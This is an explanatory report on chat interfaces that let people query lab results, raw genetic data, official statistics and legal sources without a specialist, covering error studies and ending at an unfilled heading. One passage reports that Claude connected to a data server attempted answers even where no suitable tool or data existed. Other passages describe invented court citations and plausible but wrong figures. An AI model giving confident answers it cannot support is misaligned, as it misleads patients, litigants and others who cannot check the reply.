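# Chat interfaces to expert data and the loss of specialist error-checking

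## Specialists, their data and the chat interfaces that bypass them

Laboratory results, genomes, official statistics and climate projections all take training to use correctly. People who wanted an answer from such data have usually gone through an intermediary, a specialist such as a doctor, genetic counsellor, statistician or librarian. Many now ask a chat interface instead. This is a language model, such as those behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, that answers plain-language questions about data. The answer comes in seconds, and no specialist sees the question or the reply.

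In a typical case, a laboratory finishes analyzing a blood test in the evening, and the result goes straight to the patient's online account. Two of the values are flagged as out of range and her doctor's office is closed, so she pastes the whole page into a chatbot and asks whether to worry. Professional guidance for microbiology laboratories, *The foundation for the microbiology laboratory's essential role in diagnostic stewardship*, recommends reports that patients can understand, because a physician may not be available to comment.

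KFF Health News' *An AI Assistant Can Interpret Those Lab Results for You* describes a similar case. Judith Miller, a 76-year-old in Milwaukee, had a message from her doctor saying that her routine tests were fine overall. She wrote back about two results that still puzzled her, a high carbon dioxide level and a low anion gap (calculated from the salts in the blood). While she waited for a reply, she gave the results to Claude, Anthropic's AI assistant. Claude's interpretation contained nothing alarming, and she stopped worrying.

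### What an intermediary does

Doctors and statisticians have little in common in their daily work, but as intermediaries they do the same six jobs.

- They find out what the person needs. Somebody who asks for a county's diabetes rate may want the crude rate, the plain share of residents with the disease, in order to plan clinics. Somebody comparing a county of retirees with a college town needs the age-adjusted rate, which takes out the difference in age. PLACES, a set of local health estimates from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, has both, and a statistician asks before giving either.
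- They choose the right data. Most PLACES measures come out two years after the survey behind them, so a figure for 2022 sits in the 2024 release. Mendoza, Aronson and colleagues (2026), in *Improving LLM Access to Federal Open Data*, a pilot study by fellows of a US government technology programme, found the lag mentioned for one release only, on a page outside the agency's own website.
- They judge the quality of the data. A medical record can go on listing a drug after the patient has stopped taking it, and a doctor who goes through the list with the patient strikes it off.
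- They attach caveats, statements that limit what a figure or finding can be used to conclude. A statistical office prints a reference period, a revision footnote and a note on method beside its number. According to OECD's *Protecting data quality in the AI era of official statistics* (2026), these are the things that can drop away when a chatbot passes the number on.
- They refuse unsound requests. Jason Goldman, an internist in Florida, has had patients use chatbot conversations to justify stopping lifesaving cholesterol medication, as Becker's Hospital Review's *Patients are checking physicians against AI, causing frustration* recounts. A doctor whom a patient asks to approve that plan can say no.
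- They follow up. Four weeks and a couple of messages after her first question, Miller's doctor ordered a repeat of the blood work, along with a further test that she had suggested herself. The results were normal.

Part of this work is preserved in metadata, which a model can read: definitions, units, coverage, codes, revisions and known defects. But Mendoza and colleagues argue that the people who maintain a dataset know much that is never documented, such as why a variable is coded oddly or which indicator users habitually misread. Some of the work does not depend on the data at all, such as asking a patient why she wants to know, which takes a conversation, or ordering a second test, which takes authority.

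Intermediaries also don't do all six jobs every time. Miller got a message that her tests were fine overall, which gave her an interpretation but not the explanation she wanted, and she had to press for the follow-up.

### Where the answer comes from

Chat interfaces differ in how the data get to the model, and the difference decides which of these jobs are most exposed.

In the simplest arrangement, the model answers from what it learned in training, often supplemented by a web search. In July 2025 Mendoza and colleagues asked the free versions of ChatGPT and Gemini 40 questions, ten times each, about PLACES and USAspending, the public record of US federal spending. When asked how PLACES makes its estimates, ChatGPT was right 93% of the time and Gemini 88%. When asked for actual figures, the two models together were right 2.1% of the time for PLACES and never for USAspending. Models have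 improved a great deal since, so these percentages are a poor guide to current products. The gap arose because descriptions of method are ordinary web text, which is included in training data, while the figures sit in databases behind pages that load their contents only on request, and a model's web search often fails to reach them. A user who sees a link to the PLACES website in the answer may well take a wrong figure for an official one.

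Alternatively, the user supplies the data by uploading a screenshot, spreadsheet or other file. A patient of Adam Rodman, an internist in Boston, gave ChatGPT a screenshot of his hospital results to prepare questions for his appointment. With an upload, the model doesn't have to search for the data. When Mendoza and colleagues pasted the correct database output into the prompt, ChatGPT read off the right value nearly every time. But the user has taken over the job of choosing the data, usually without knowing it, and the model lacks anything the user leaves out. For a blood result, that could be last year's values, the patient's medicines or the reason for the test.

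The newest arrangement lets the model query a live source. Most developers now do this through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that Anthropic released in November 2024 for connecting AI assistants to outside tools and databases. Before that, every pairing of an AI product with a database needed its own custom code. Anthropic's *What is Model Context Protocol?* (2025) compares the standard to USB-C, a single plug that replaced many different cables.

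MCP has two sides. The chat application contains a client, and whoever wants to make a database available runs a server in front of it. The server offers a list of tools, each with a description of what it does and what it needs to be told. Suppose a user asks what percentage of adults in Worcester County, Massachusetts, went to the dentist in 2018:

1. The model looks through the tools on offer and finds one whose description mentions fetching data from PLACES.
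2. It reads which details the tool requires, in this case a year, a code for the measure and a geographic level.
3. It fills them in from the question: 2018, the code for dental visits, county.
4. The server turns these into a formal query, sends it to the database and hands the result back.
5. The model puts the result into a sentence.

On the *eSankhyiki MCP Server* from India's statistics ministry (MoSPI), the model lists the datasets, browses the indicators in one of them and looks up the available filters before fetching the data.

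The database supplies the figure, but the model still selects which figure to retrieve and generates the wording of the answer. Luke Keller, chief innovation officer of the US Census Bureau, likened MCP to a "switchboard operator" and called it "one of many answers", according to FedScoop's *Federal officials tap open-source standard to improve GenAI access to public data*. MCP passes on a request whether or not it is for the right data. Much therefore depends on who writes the tool descriptions, where a dataset's keepers can record what they know about it. Outsiders can write these descriptions too, and several unofficial servers for Census data were in circulation when Mendoza and colleagues did their work.

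Accuracy on retrieving figures rose from 18% to 95% in the pilot when the model, this time Claude Sonnet 4, could query the two datasets live through servers. ChatGPT had declined to answer 22% of the retrieval questions and Gemini 80%, but Claude with a server declined only 3.4% and was more inclined to attempt an answer even where the right tool or data did not exist. The comparison is loose because it sets Claude with a server against two other models without one. Still, a user who gets a refusal at least knows that something is missing. In a demonstration that FedScoop describes, Claude without the server searched for a figure on short sleep, failed to find it, said so and explained how to look it up. With the server, it gave the figure at once, with a confidence interval.

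### How far the change has gone

American health care has moved furthest, partly because of a law unrelated to AI. The 21st Century Cures Act forbids "information blocking", and the federal rule that implements it took effect on April 5, 2021. Hospitals had commonly held back sensitive results until a clinician had looked at them. A general policy of doing so probably counts as blocking under the rule, so many organisations now release results as soon as they are ready.

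In *Association of Immediate Release of Test Results to Patients With Implications*, Steitz, Sulieman, Wright and colleagues (2021) studied the kinds of test result that Vanderbilt University Medical Center used to delay before it began complying that January. The share that patients saw before any clinician did rose from 10.4% to 40.3%. Faster access also increased the demand for somebody to explain the results. The median number of messages that patients sent within six hours of opening one rose from 77.5 to 146 a day.

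Richwine, Steitz and Everson (2026) analysed a 2024 national government survey in *Patient-Reported Experiences With Viewing and Understanding Test Results in Patient Portals*. Of people with a recent test, 58% had looked at results online before hearing from a clinician, as had 76% of those who used their online record at all. Two thirds of these early viewers said they understood the results and their meaning well or very well, though Richwine and colleagues think these self-ratings may be too generous. By comparison, 89% of people who had been to an appointment said that clinicians usually or always explained things clearly. Rutgers Bloustein School's *Lindenfeld et al. Find Most Patients View Test Results Before the Doctor* (2026) reproduces another analysis of the same survey, in which 26.8% of early viewers said they understood "fairly well" and only 6.6% said they understood poorly.

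Some patients now use chatbots in this interval between receiving a result and talking to a doctor. KFF (2026), a health policy nonprofit, polled 1,343 US adults in February and March 2026. In the past year, 19% had used AI to explain medical tests, lab results or diagnoses, and 13% had at some point uploaded personal medical information such as test results or doctors' notes. Among those who used AI for health, 28% said a major reason was that they had received a result before they could discuss it with a provider. Pew Research Center's *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health* (2026), based on a larger survey in June, found that 20% use chatbots to understand lab results. The two polls used different samples and wording but differed by only a point, so one adult in five is a fairly safe estimate. Use is also growing. A later poll by KFF (2026), published in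 June, found that 29% used AI for health information at least monthly, up from about 17% two years before.

In KFF's first poll, 58% of those who had asked AI about their physical health said they followed up with a doctor or other provider. These people use the chatbot before seeing a specialist, and its answers shape what they ask. The rest did not consult a provider afterwards, at least on that occasion.

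The companies have meanwhile removed the need to upload anything. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils ChatGPT Health to Review Test Results, Diets* (2026) reported that OpenAI had opened a waiting list in January 2026 for ChatGPT Health, which could connect to medical records, wearable devices and wellness apps. Early testers had more than 70% of their health conversations outside ChatGPT's separate health space. So when OpenAI opened the connections to adult users in the United States on July 23, it let the model use a person's records in any conversation, with permission. OpenAI's *Launching Health in ChatGPT* (2026) reports that more than 300 million people a week ask ChatGPT health-related questions, though many of those questions involve no personal data. It also cautions that connected records may be incomplete or out of date and asks users to check important details against the original source,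 which leaves patients to judge the quality of the data.

Statistical offices have also built these interfaces, though so far with fewer users to show for it. India's launched a trial version of its MCP server on February 6, 2026, and by March it covered 21 statistical products, according to Press Information Bureau's *AI-Driven Transformation of India's Statistical and Data Ecosystem* (2026). Latvia's runs three servers, which are free and require no registration. One lets users question more than 1,000 tables, with data going back to 1920, and ask things such as "What is Latvia's population in 2025?", according to Central Statistical Bureau of Latvia's *MCP Servers*. Data Commons, a Google project that brings public statistics together, released a server in late 2025. The sample questions in its announcement include a request to compare life expectancy, inequality and growth across the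 BRICS countries (Data Commons, 2025). A statistician would be unlikely to answer that without first asking about definitions. Users initially had to install and run the software themselves, but Google has hosted it free of charge since February 2026 (Data Commons, 2026).

These announcements show that the connections exist, but they don't show how many people use them. The protocol has spread. Model Context Protocol's *MCP joins Agentic AI Foundation* (2025) reported 10,000 active servers, for all kinds of purposes, and support in ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Microsoft Copilot. But a member of the public who wants an unemployment rate is still more likely to ask a chatbot with no such connection. Mendoza and colleagues counted 12 million visits to federal websites from ChatGPT in August 2025, which excludes everyone who read the answer without clicking through.

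### The case for direct access

Specialists are scarce, slow and expensive, and many people never had one. In KFF's first poll, about a fifth of people who used AI for health information said the cost of seeing a provider was a major reason. Nearly as many said a major reason was that they had no regular provider or could not get an appointment. Cost was a major reason for 32% of users with household incomes below $40,000, and lack of a provider or appointment was one for 38% of users under 30. Laura Adams, an adviser on AI to the National Academy of Medicine, says in Scientific American's *A third of Americans say they've asked AI* that "it's better than nothing." She argues that the fair comparison is with the care people would really get, which may be none.

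Patients also prefer immediate access. Steitz, Turer, Lin and colleagues (2023) surveyed 8,139 people at four academic medical centres for *Perspectives of Patients About Immediate Access to Test Results*, and 96% wanted their results immediately, even if no clinician had reviewed them. Some reported more worry after an abnormal result, but few of them want to return to the old delay, which spared them that worry by letting others decide what they could bear to know.

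The argument is stronger for official statistics, since hardly anyone has a statistician to call. Querying a government database directly takes programming skill, and using the tables on the website takes patience. Keller points out that much Census data has always reached the public through indirect sources. A chatbot often replaces a newspaper article, or a half-remembered number from a website that copied it from somewhere else, and these sources also left out the footnotes. The OECD accepts that AI can make official figures easier to find and perhaps to understand, but worries that the useful forms of access will end up behind paid assistants.

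In medicine, the argument that chatbots help where specialists are scarce applies to fewer people than its advocates tend to suggest. Pew found that 48% of upper-income Americans use chatbots for health, compared with 28% of lower-income Americans, and 44% of college graduates, compared with 23% of those with no more than a high school education. In KFF's poll, 65% of users named speed as a major reason, more than named any other. The typical user in the United States therefore seems to have a doctor but not want to wait, and "better than nothing" doesn't settle whether a chatbot is a good choice for that person. The alternative may be a message the next morning or, as Miller found, a month of asking.

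## What specialists catch when they check

How much people lose by going without a specialist depends on how many errors the specialist would have caught, which varies widely between fields. Consumer genetic testing offers some of the better evidence, because customers could download their own genetic data long before chatbots could interpret it, and some later went to a clinical laboratory for a second test.

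### Raw genetic data without a counsellor

By 2019 more than 26 million people had taken a consumer genetic test, according to *False Alarms in Consumer Genomics Add to Public Fear*. Companies such as 23andMe and AncestryDNA measure thousands of variants, places where one person's DNA differs from another's, but interpret only some of them. Customers can download all the results as raw data and upload them to a third-party website for more health information.

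Tandy-Connor, Guiltinan and colleagues (2018), in *False-positive results released by direct-to-consumer genetic tests*, reviewed the cases of 49 patients whose clinicians had sent a sample to Ambry Genetics, a commercial laboratory in California, because of something in the patient's raw data. Most of the patients were healthy, and nearly nine in ten of the orders concerned cancer genes. The laboratory sequenced the DNA, reading it letter by letter instead of spot-checking it. It confirmed 26 of the 43 variants it looked for, and the other 17, or 40%, weren't there. Eight of these false positives were in BRCA1 or BRCA2, genes in which a harmful variant can lead a woman to have her breasts removed as a precaution.

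The laboratory also found mistakes of interpretation. The raw data or a third-party website had labelled eight variants "increased risk", but Ambry classified seven as benign and the eighth as of unknown significance. One, in BRCA2, has a frequency of about 23% in the general population, which is far too high for a variant that causes disease. Several of the 26 confirmed variants were also harmless or of uncertain significance, so by the laboratory's classifications only 21 of the original 43 were both present and linked to disease.

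One patient brought a clinician five "mutations" that seemed to point to Ehlers–Danlos syndrome, a connective tissue disorder. The clinician ordered a 22-gene panel, which came back negative. Ambry then asked for the original report, which came from a third-party website. One of the five variants was absent from the patient's DNA, and the other four were in regions with no proven link to disease.

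The 40% figure is rough. The sample is small, the laboratory sells the confirmation tests, and every patient had already found a clinician willing to order one. Half of the confirmed variants were well-known BRCA variants that are relatively common in people of Ashkenazi Jewish descent, and the consumer tests got all 13 right. The percentage would have been different for customers with a different mix of ancestries.

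*Use of SNP chips to detect rare pathogenic variants* (Weedon, Jackson and colleagues, 2021) avoided most of these problems by testing the technology on people who had not come forward with a worrying result. Most consumer companies use a SNP chip, which tests DNA at several hundred thousand preselected positions. For each position, software plots each person's signal as a dot and sorts the dots into clusters, one for each version of the DNA. If many people carry the less common version, their dots form a clear cluster. If only one person in the batch carries it, that person's dot is hard to distinguish from noise.

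Weedon and colleagues compared chip readings with sequencing for 49,908 participants in UK Biobank, a large research cohort. For common variants, about 99% of the chips' positive readings were right. For variants with a frequency below 0.001%, sequencing confirmed only 754 of 4,757 positive readings, or 16%.

The chips flagged a disease-causing BRCA variant in 889 people, of whom 37 (4.2%) had one. This pooled figure understates the accuracy of the main chip, on which 32 of 189 flags were right, or 17%. The other 700 flags came from an older chip that UK Biobank had used for only 4,037 of these participants, and five of them were right. Another 70 people carried a BRCA variant that the chips were designed to detect but missed.

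Cancer records supported the sequencing results. People with a positive chip result had BRCA-related cancers at about the same rate as people without one (odds ratio 1.31, with a confidence interval that just includes 1). For people with a positive sequencing result, the odds were about four times as high as for people without one.

### Why a very accurate test can be wrong half the time

A patient with a positive result wants to know how likely it is to be right. Statisticians call this the positive predictive value, the share of positive results that are true. It depends on the test and on how rare the condition is.

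Suppose 1 person in 10,000 carries a variant. A test finds every carrier, but it also wrongly flags 1 non-carrier in 10,000. Among a million people, the test flags all 100 carriers and about 100 of the 999,900 non-carriers. So about half of the roughly 200 people who test positive don't have the variant, although the test is right for 99.99% of the people who take it.

If 1 person in 100 carried the variant, the same test would flag 10,000 carriers and only 99 others, and 99% of its positive results would be right. In general:

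positive predictive value = (sensitivity × prevalence) ÷ (sensitivity × prevalence + false positive rate × (1 − prevalence))

Sensitivity is the share of carriers that the test finds, and prevalence is the share of people who are carriers. As prevalence falls towards zero, false positives come to outnumber true positives unless the false positive rate falls with it.

Raw data make the problem worse because they cover so many rare variants. With 10,000 variants and an error rate of 1 in 10,000 for each, customers would have one false alarm each on average. Weedon and colleagues also examined data from 21 customers of 23andMe who had published both their chip data and their full sequences. In 20 of the 21, the chip had reported at least one rare disease-causing variant that the person didn't have.

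Companies know about this, and many apply extra quality control to the variants they report on, including sequencing for important ones. The other variants in the download don't get these checks, and a rare variant looks just like a common one in the file. A wrong reading there is a silent error, because it looks like any other result and nothing shows that it failed. *False Alarms in Consumer Genomics* recounts cases of people who believed, based on consumer results, that they or their child had a potentially fatal heart condition. Surgery or other medical action followed in some of these cases.

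A negative result can also mislead. Consumer tests for hereditary breast and ovarian cancer usually look for only the three BRCA variants that are common in people of Ashkenazi Jewish descent. *Retrospective Cohort Study on the Limitations of Direct-to-Consumer Genetic Screening* reports that, in everyone else, such a test would miss more than 90% of actionable findings in cancer genes. Horton, Crawford and colleagues (2019), in *Direct-to-consumer genetic testing*, therefore advise doctors to refer patients who meet the criteria for a genetics clinic, whatever the consumer test found.

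### Giving the file to a chatbot

Some people now use language models to analyze their raw data. In *Analysis of my DNA*, Crosa describes having Claude write a program to read his 23andMe file on his own computer. He checked the program's output against his official 23andMe reports, then explored variants related to conditions he already had or that ran in his family.

Most users are unlikely to be this careful. Starting from known conditions is sensible because a positive result is more often right when there is an independent reason to expect it. Comparing the results with the official reports is a weaker safeguard than it looks. It shows that the program read the file correctly, but the company has usually taken extra care over the variants in its reports, so agreement on those is little evidence that the rare variants elsewhere in the file are correct.

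Nobody seems to have measured how often chatbots pass on false alarms from raw data, and the closest evidence concerns other tasks. *Performance and limitations of four large language models in genetic counseling* (Zhong, Huang and colleagues, 2026) found that each model correctly answered more than 90% of single-choice and true-false questions about thalassaemia, an inherited blood disorder. In a survey, *Patient and Family Perspectives on Generative AI Tools in Rare Diseases*, one parent described a chatbot that confused two types of mutation, frameshift and nonsense, when reading a genetic report. The parent knew enough genetics to catch the error, which most users might have missed.

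A model can do part of a genetic counsellor's work, such as pointing out that a variant is too common to be dangerous or explaining why a chip result for a rare variant needs confirming. *ChatTogoVar* (Mitsuhashi, Fujiwara and Yamaguchi, 2026) connected a model to a database of variants so that it would draw on recorded frequencies and clinical significance, which should help with wrong labels. But the database doesn't record whether a particular customer has the variant. Ambry caught its 17 false alarms by testing new samples. A chatbot can't do this, so the most useful thing it could do for those patients would be to refer them to a laboratory.

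A chatbot that recommends a confirmation test would still be an improvement on what many customers had. Genetic counsellors are in short supply, and Tandy-Connor and colleagues mention third-party websites that just looked a variant up in a public database and repeated the classification they found.

### Pharmacists and librarians

Raw genetic data are unusually unreliable because nobody has checked them before the customer gets them. A doctor has already considered a prescription before a pharmacist sees it, so the pharmacist should find much less to correct.

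*Pharmacists’ Interventions on Electronic Prescriptions from Various Specialty Wards* covers a year at a Malaysian public hospital. Pharmacists proposed changes to 11,922 of 357,760 electronic prescriptions, or 3.3%, and the prescribers accepted 95.5% of the proposals. *Prescribing errors in electronic prescriptions for outpatients intercepted by pharmacists* reports a lower rate at a Chinese hospital for women and children, 1.9 errors per 1,000 orders. Over three months, that came to more than 500 errors, 76 of them severe. The hospital's software already blocked any prescription with a missing component, such as the date or the doctor's signature, so the errors the pharmacists caught were mostly in complete prescriptions.

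These counts include only the errors that pharmacists noticed, so they don't show how many got through. *Pharmacist's interventions in factors contributing to medication errors reduces medication errors* comes closer to measuring the errors that remain. On a rehabilitation ward where patients managed their own medicines, 41% of patients made an error when the ward had one pharmacist and 28% when it had two. The two figures come from separate periods, so something else may also have changed. Even with two pharmacists, more than a quarter of patients made an error, including 11 of the 40 whom a pharmacist had specifically helped.

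Librarians check the question more than the data. In a reference interview, a librarian asks what somebody needs before looking anything up, because people often ask for something broader or narrower. But librarians' answers are often wrong. Researchers have tested libraries by posing as ordinary users and asking factual questions whose answers they already knew. In 1986, Peter Hernon and Charles McClure summed up the results as the "55 percent rule" because librarians answered about 55 percent of the questions correctly.

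The rule probably understates how well libraries served people, since testers tend to choose questions hard enough to separate good libraries from bad ones. Librarians also scored about 55% in a statewide test in Maryland in the 1980s, but they did better when they asked further questions and checked at the end that the answer was complete. For simple facts, then, a chatbot with a fairly high error rate could have matched many reference desks. The bigger loss is probably the conversation good librarians had with people before answering.

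### Invented citations in court

A person without a lawyer has no one to check the cases a chatbot cites before filing a document in court, but the other side and the judge both have good reason to look them up afterwards. When a cited case does not exist, the court often says so in a written decision, so this is one of the few kinds of chatbot error that anyone can count.

Damien Charlotin, a legal researcher in Paris, keeps a database of these decisions from around the world. With a few exceptions, he includes a case only if the court found or implied that somebody had relied on content an AI had invented. *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026) reports that he had identified 2,334 cases by late November 2026.

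People representing themselves account for most recorded court cases involving AI hallucinations. *Confronting the Hard Numbers Behind Lawyers, AI, and Phantom Precedents* (Langham, 2026) counts 668 American entries for 2026 up to July 27, of which 405 involved self-represented litigants and 256 involved lawyers. *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (Lee, 2026) attributes 64% of 100 confirmed or suspected British incidents to self-represented litigants and 18% to lawyers. In Canada, self-represented litigants accounted for 78% of 111 decisions, according to Law360 Canada.

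Lee warns that such figures are not error rates. Nobody knows how many documents each group drafted with AI, so the totals can't show which group is more careless, only that many lawyers also file a model's output without checking it. In April 2026 Sullivan & Cromwell, one of the best-known American law firms, apologised to a bankruptcy court for a motion with fabricated and misquoted citations, which the opposing firm had found.

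The number of new cases seems to be falling. Robert gives 462 for the first quarter of 2026, 435 for the second, 376 for the third and 117 for the fourth so far. Charlotin largely credits better models, but some of the drop may disappear as he catches up. His database held 1,340 cases in April and has since grown by 994. Only 928 cases in it date from April onwards, so he must still be adding older ones.

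Better models are a plausible cause, but progress hasn't been steady. Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026), in *Who Checks the Citations?*, gave the same 92 legal drafting requests to eight models that had each been the default in the free version of ChatGPT, the last of them from late 2025, and looked up more than 8,000 citations. About 25% of the citations from early models were invented, compared with 1.23% from the best version from mid-2024 and 6.57% from GPT-5.1. Newer models also cited more cases per document, and more obscure ones, which take longer to check.

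Charlotin doesn't consider the problem a major one, and 2,334 cases is a small number compared with the 633,000 civil cases pending in American federal courts in 2025, according to *Can AI reduce burdens on courts by automatically verifying citations?* by Liu, Stammbach and Henderson. But the database mostly contains the errors that are easiest to catch. Anyone with access to a legal database can establish that a case doesn't exist, whereas somebody has to read a real case to discover that it doesn't support the argument. Law360 Canada describes its own count as a minimum, since it leaves out any false citation that the judge, the opposing lawyer and the parties all missed.

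A check this late also does little for the person who relied on the chatbot. It protects the court and the other side, but the litigant may still lose money or the case. In April 2026 a court in Oregon dismissed a woman's challenge to a decision by the state's utility commission because her filing cited three cases that didn't exist. A lawyer who looked up the cases before she filed would have spared her the dismissal.

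### Errors that leave no record

Errors in court filings can be counted because the filings are permanent, an opponent has a motive to check them and a judge records the result. Of these conditions, scientific papers reliably meet only permanence, but that is enough for someone to check them later. *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (Yin, 2026) audited 111 million references in 2.5 million papers and estimated that at least 146,932 of the references from 2025 were invented. Journals and preprint servers had caught only a fraction of them.

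A private conversation about a blood test or a genome meets none of the conditions. The user sees the answer but usually can't judge it. The company may keep a log, but it doesn't contain the later diagnosis that would show whether the answer was right. Judith Miller could be confident in Claude's reassurance about her blood test because her doctor repeated the test, but many people who ask a chatbot about their health don't follow up with a provider.

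A lack of reported harm is therefore weak evidence that the answers are good. The errors that surface are also a skewed sample. A person with a false alarm tends to see a doctor, who may order the test that exposes it, which is how Ambry was able to count 17 of them. Someone who is wrongly reassured by a chatbot has no reason to go. If the disease appears years later, neither the patient nor her doctor is likely to trace the delay to that conversation.

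## How a plain question becomes a figure, and where it goes wrong

Researchers can check a model's answers about official statistics against the figures the statistical office published, whereas a wrong answer about a blood test may never come to light. When they have done so, most of the wrong figures looked plausible, and many were real figures that answered a slightly different question.

### One question, three right answers

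A hypothetical town has 1,000 young people. Of these, 400 are in the labour force, meaning they have a job or are looking for one, and 80 of those 400 are unemployed. Most of the other 600 are still in education. Somebody asks a chat interface, "How many young people are unemployed?"

The literal answer is 80. Most people who ask this want a percentage, though, and there are two to choose from:

unemployment rate = unemployed ÷ labour force = 80 ÷ 400 = 20%

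unemployment ratio = unemployed ÷ all young people = 80 ÷ 1,000 = 8%

Someone who wants to know how hard it is for young people to find work needs the rate, while someone who wants to know what share of the generation is out of work and looking needs the ratio. Both figures are correct, but each would mislead a person who needed the other.

They can also move differently. Suppose that 80 of the young people with jobs go back to college full-time, which shrinks the labour force to 320. The number of unemployed people is still 80, so the ratio stays at 8%, but the rate rises to 25%. Somebody who saw only the rate might conclude that young people were losing their jobs.

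An answer can also confuse percentage points with percent. If unemployment rises from 20% to 25%, it has risen by 5 percentage points, or by 25 percent, because 5 is a quarter of 20. An answer that unemployment "rose by 5%" is wrong, because a 5% rise from 20% would bring it only to 21%.

### Six steps and their typical errors

Suppose the user asks how many young people are unemployed and whether things are getting worse. A chat interface that can reach the data might answer like this:

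1. Interpret the question. The model takes "young" to mean 15 to 24 and "how many" to mean the unemployment rate.
2. Choose a dataset. It picks the annual labour force survey over a count of people who claim benefits.
3. Choose filters and units. It selects the codes for the town, the last two years, the age group and "percentage of the labour force".
4. Run the query. The database sends back 20 and 25.
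5. Transform the result. The model subtracts one from the other.
6. Word the answer. "The youth unemployment rate is 25%, up 5 percentage points on last year."

When a model misinterprets a question, it typically settles on one meaning without telling the user. *Why the official statistics community needs StatGPT* (Tebrake, 2025), a set of slides from the International Monetary Fund (IMF), gives the example of a request for growth and inflation indicators for the G7, a group of seven large advanced economies. It lists 20 places to look and 11 series that might fit, several of them rival measures of inflation. In another example from the slides, generative AI produced a debt figure of 117.1. The IMF's own publication had 123.256 for gross debt and 97.594 for net debt, so the answer matched neither, and it was unclear which one the model had picked. Giving Compass reports that in a test on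 public education and workforce data, models answered different questions from the ones the testers had asked, and the wrong information was hard to detect.

Specialists write ambiguous questions too. Lageweg, Goes and colleagues (2026), in *A Text-to-SQL Benchmark for Official Statistics*, tested four models on more than 2,000 tables from Statistics Netherlands, whose experts had checked every question. One question was about the average number of students attending small Roman Catholic primary schools during 2003 and 2004. The expected answer is 13,755, the total enrolment in all such schools, averaged over the two years. Many readers would expect the average per school, which can't be more than 100 because a small school here has fewer than 101 pupils.

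A model often chooses the wrong dataset because a large catalogue contains many near-duplicates. Dutch municipalities change from year to year, so the office publishes separate regional tables whose descriptions may differ only in the year. One table may count biomass as green energy while another leaves it out. Lageweg and colleagues used a search tool to find tables for the models. Its first five results included every table needed for 65% of the English questions and 56% of the Dutch ones. GPT 6, the strongest of the four models, scored 0.87 out of 1 for selecting the right data when it received the correct English tables, and 0.62 when it relied on the search results. The search tool largely caused that drop, but a user would still get the same wrong figure.

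Finding the right source is also the main difficulty on the open web. In *CIVI*, Liu, Zhong and colleagues (2026) gave ten models with live web search about 4,000 multiple-choice questions on government information in Canada, the United States and Australia. They traced 72% of the failures to retrieval rather than gaps in the models' knowledge. The best model got 78% right, compared with 93% for five people who had a search engine and unlimited time. A person in a hurry would probably do worse than those five.

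Wrong filters tend to be the most common error in studies that count errors by type. The columns in statistical tables hold codes. In one Dutch table, A041906 stands for schools with fewer than 101 pupils and A041907 for the next size up. Even with the correct tables, the models in the Dutch benchmark missed a required filter in 18–23% of English queries and 27–35% of Dutch ones, usually because they filtered on a wrong code rather than leaving the filter out. All four models chose wrong codes on the same 45 of 307 English questions, so a user who asked a second chatbot to confirm the answer would often have got another wrong one. An audit in *Certified Against Which Oracle?* (2026) found a similar pattern in other databases. Of 288 queries that ran but didn't fit the question, 129 had a wrong filter and 44, the next largest group, combined tables wrongly.

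The town's figure could be 20% or 8% depending on whether a single code stands for "percentage of the labour force" or "percentage of the population". A statistician who pulls the figure by hand can also choose the wrong one, but she can see the column headings and knows that the two measures differ.

When a model transforms the data, it tends to divide by the wrong number or combine figures that don't belong together. *Understanding, Detecting, and Repairing Real-World In-Context-Learning-Based Text-to-SQL Errors* (Shen, Wan and colleagues, 2026) examined 4,602 incorrect queries from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o, both now old, and often found the wrong numerator or denominator in a ratio. Newer models can avoid many arithmetic mistakes by writing code. *Trusting your LLM* (Dotter and Shao, 2026) found that running code made models substantially more accurate on complex statistical data, whereas reasoning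 alone produced large errors. But code doesn't help if the model has chosen the wrong calculation. In the Dutch benchmark, 24% of the queries that ran and selected exactly the right data still didn't return exactly the expected numbers.

Finally, a model can attach the wrong description to a correct number. The town's 20% youth unemployment rate means that one in five young people *in the labour force* is unemployed. Among all young people, the share is about one in twelve, so restating the rate as "one in five young people is unemployed" is wrong. Journalists can make this mistake as easily as models.

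### Why a query that runs proves little

The computer reliably catches mistakes only when it runs the query. If a model misspells a column name, the database returns an error and the model can try again. Such failures are now uncommon. In the Dutch benchmark, 158 of 2,431 queries (6.5%) failed to run, usually because they referred to a column that wasn't available at that point.

A database checks whether a request is well formed. It can't check whether the request fits the user's question, because it has no record of what the user wanted to know, so it accepts both 80 ÷ 400 and 80 ÷ 1,000 as valid divisions. *TAHOE* (2026) distinguishes errors by who can find them. The database detects syntax errors by itself, but for a semantic error, where the query runs and fetches the wrong data, someone has to look at the result or compare it with a known answer. A user who asks a chatbot for a statistic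 has no known answer and usually lacks the training to judge the query.

Some semantic errors are hard to spot even for people who can read the code. Shen and colleagues describe two queries that produced no warning. One searched for the fastest driver in a racing database that stored lap speeds as text. Sorted as text, 91.610 ranks above 257.320 because 9 comes after 2. In the other, the database divided two whole numbers and dropped the decimals, so it returned 1 instead of 1.416.

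As systems improve, they seem to get rid of the visible errors first. *Reward Blindness* (2026) compares four older systems, all built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, on the same 1,534 database questions:

| System | Correct answers | Semantic errors as a share of all wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| DIN-SQL | 39% | 84% |
| Plain prompt | 59% | 86% |
| MAC-SQL | 60% | 95% |
| CHESS | 68% | 99% |

The best system made about half as many errors as the worst, but its errors were harder for users to notice. Of its 497 wrong answers, 490 were semantic, while the worst system sometimes failed visibly.

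Asking the model to correct itself doesn't solve this. In *Querying an astronomical database using large language models* (2026), which used Claude Opus 4.6, semantic errors remained after self-correction because no error message prompted a change. A faulty query can also return the right answer by luck. *ESQ-Bench* (2026) uses the term "silent divergence" for a query that returns the expected result on the test data but breaks a condition of the question. For example, a query that handles missing values wrongly can still give the right total when no values are missing.

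The people who write the reference answers for these tests make similar mistakes. Shen and colleagues examined 12,340 queries and could not reliably judge 1,905 of them, in about half of those cases because the reference query was wrong. A human audit in *Certified Against Which Oracle?* estimated that the model's query fitted the question better than the reference query did for 17.5% of 508 questions. An expert's query should therefore be checked too, although the expert can at least explain her choices.

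### The IMF's test of ChatGPT

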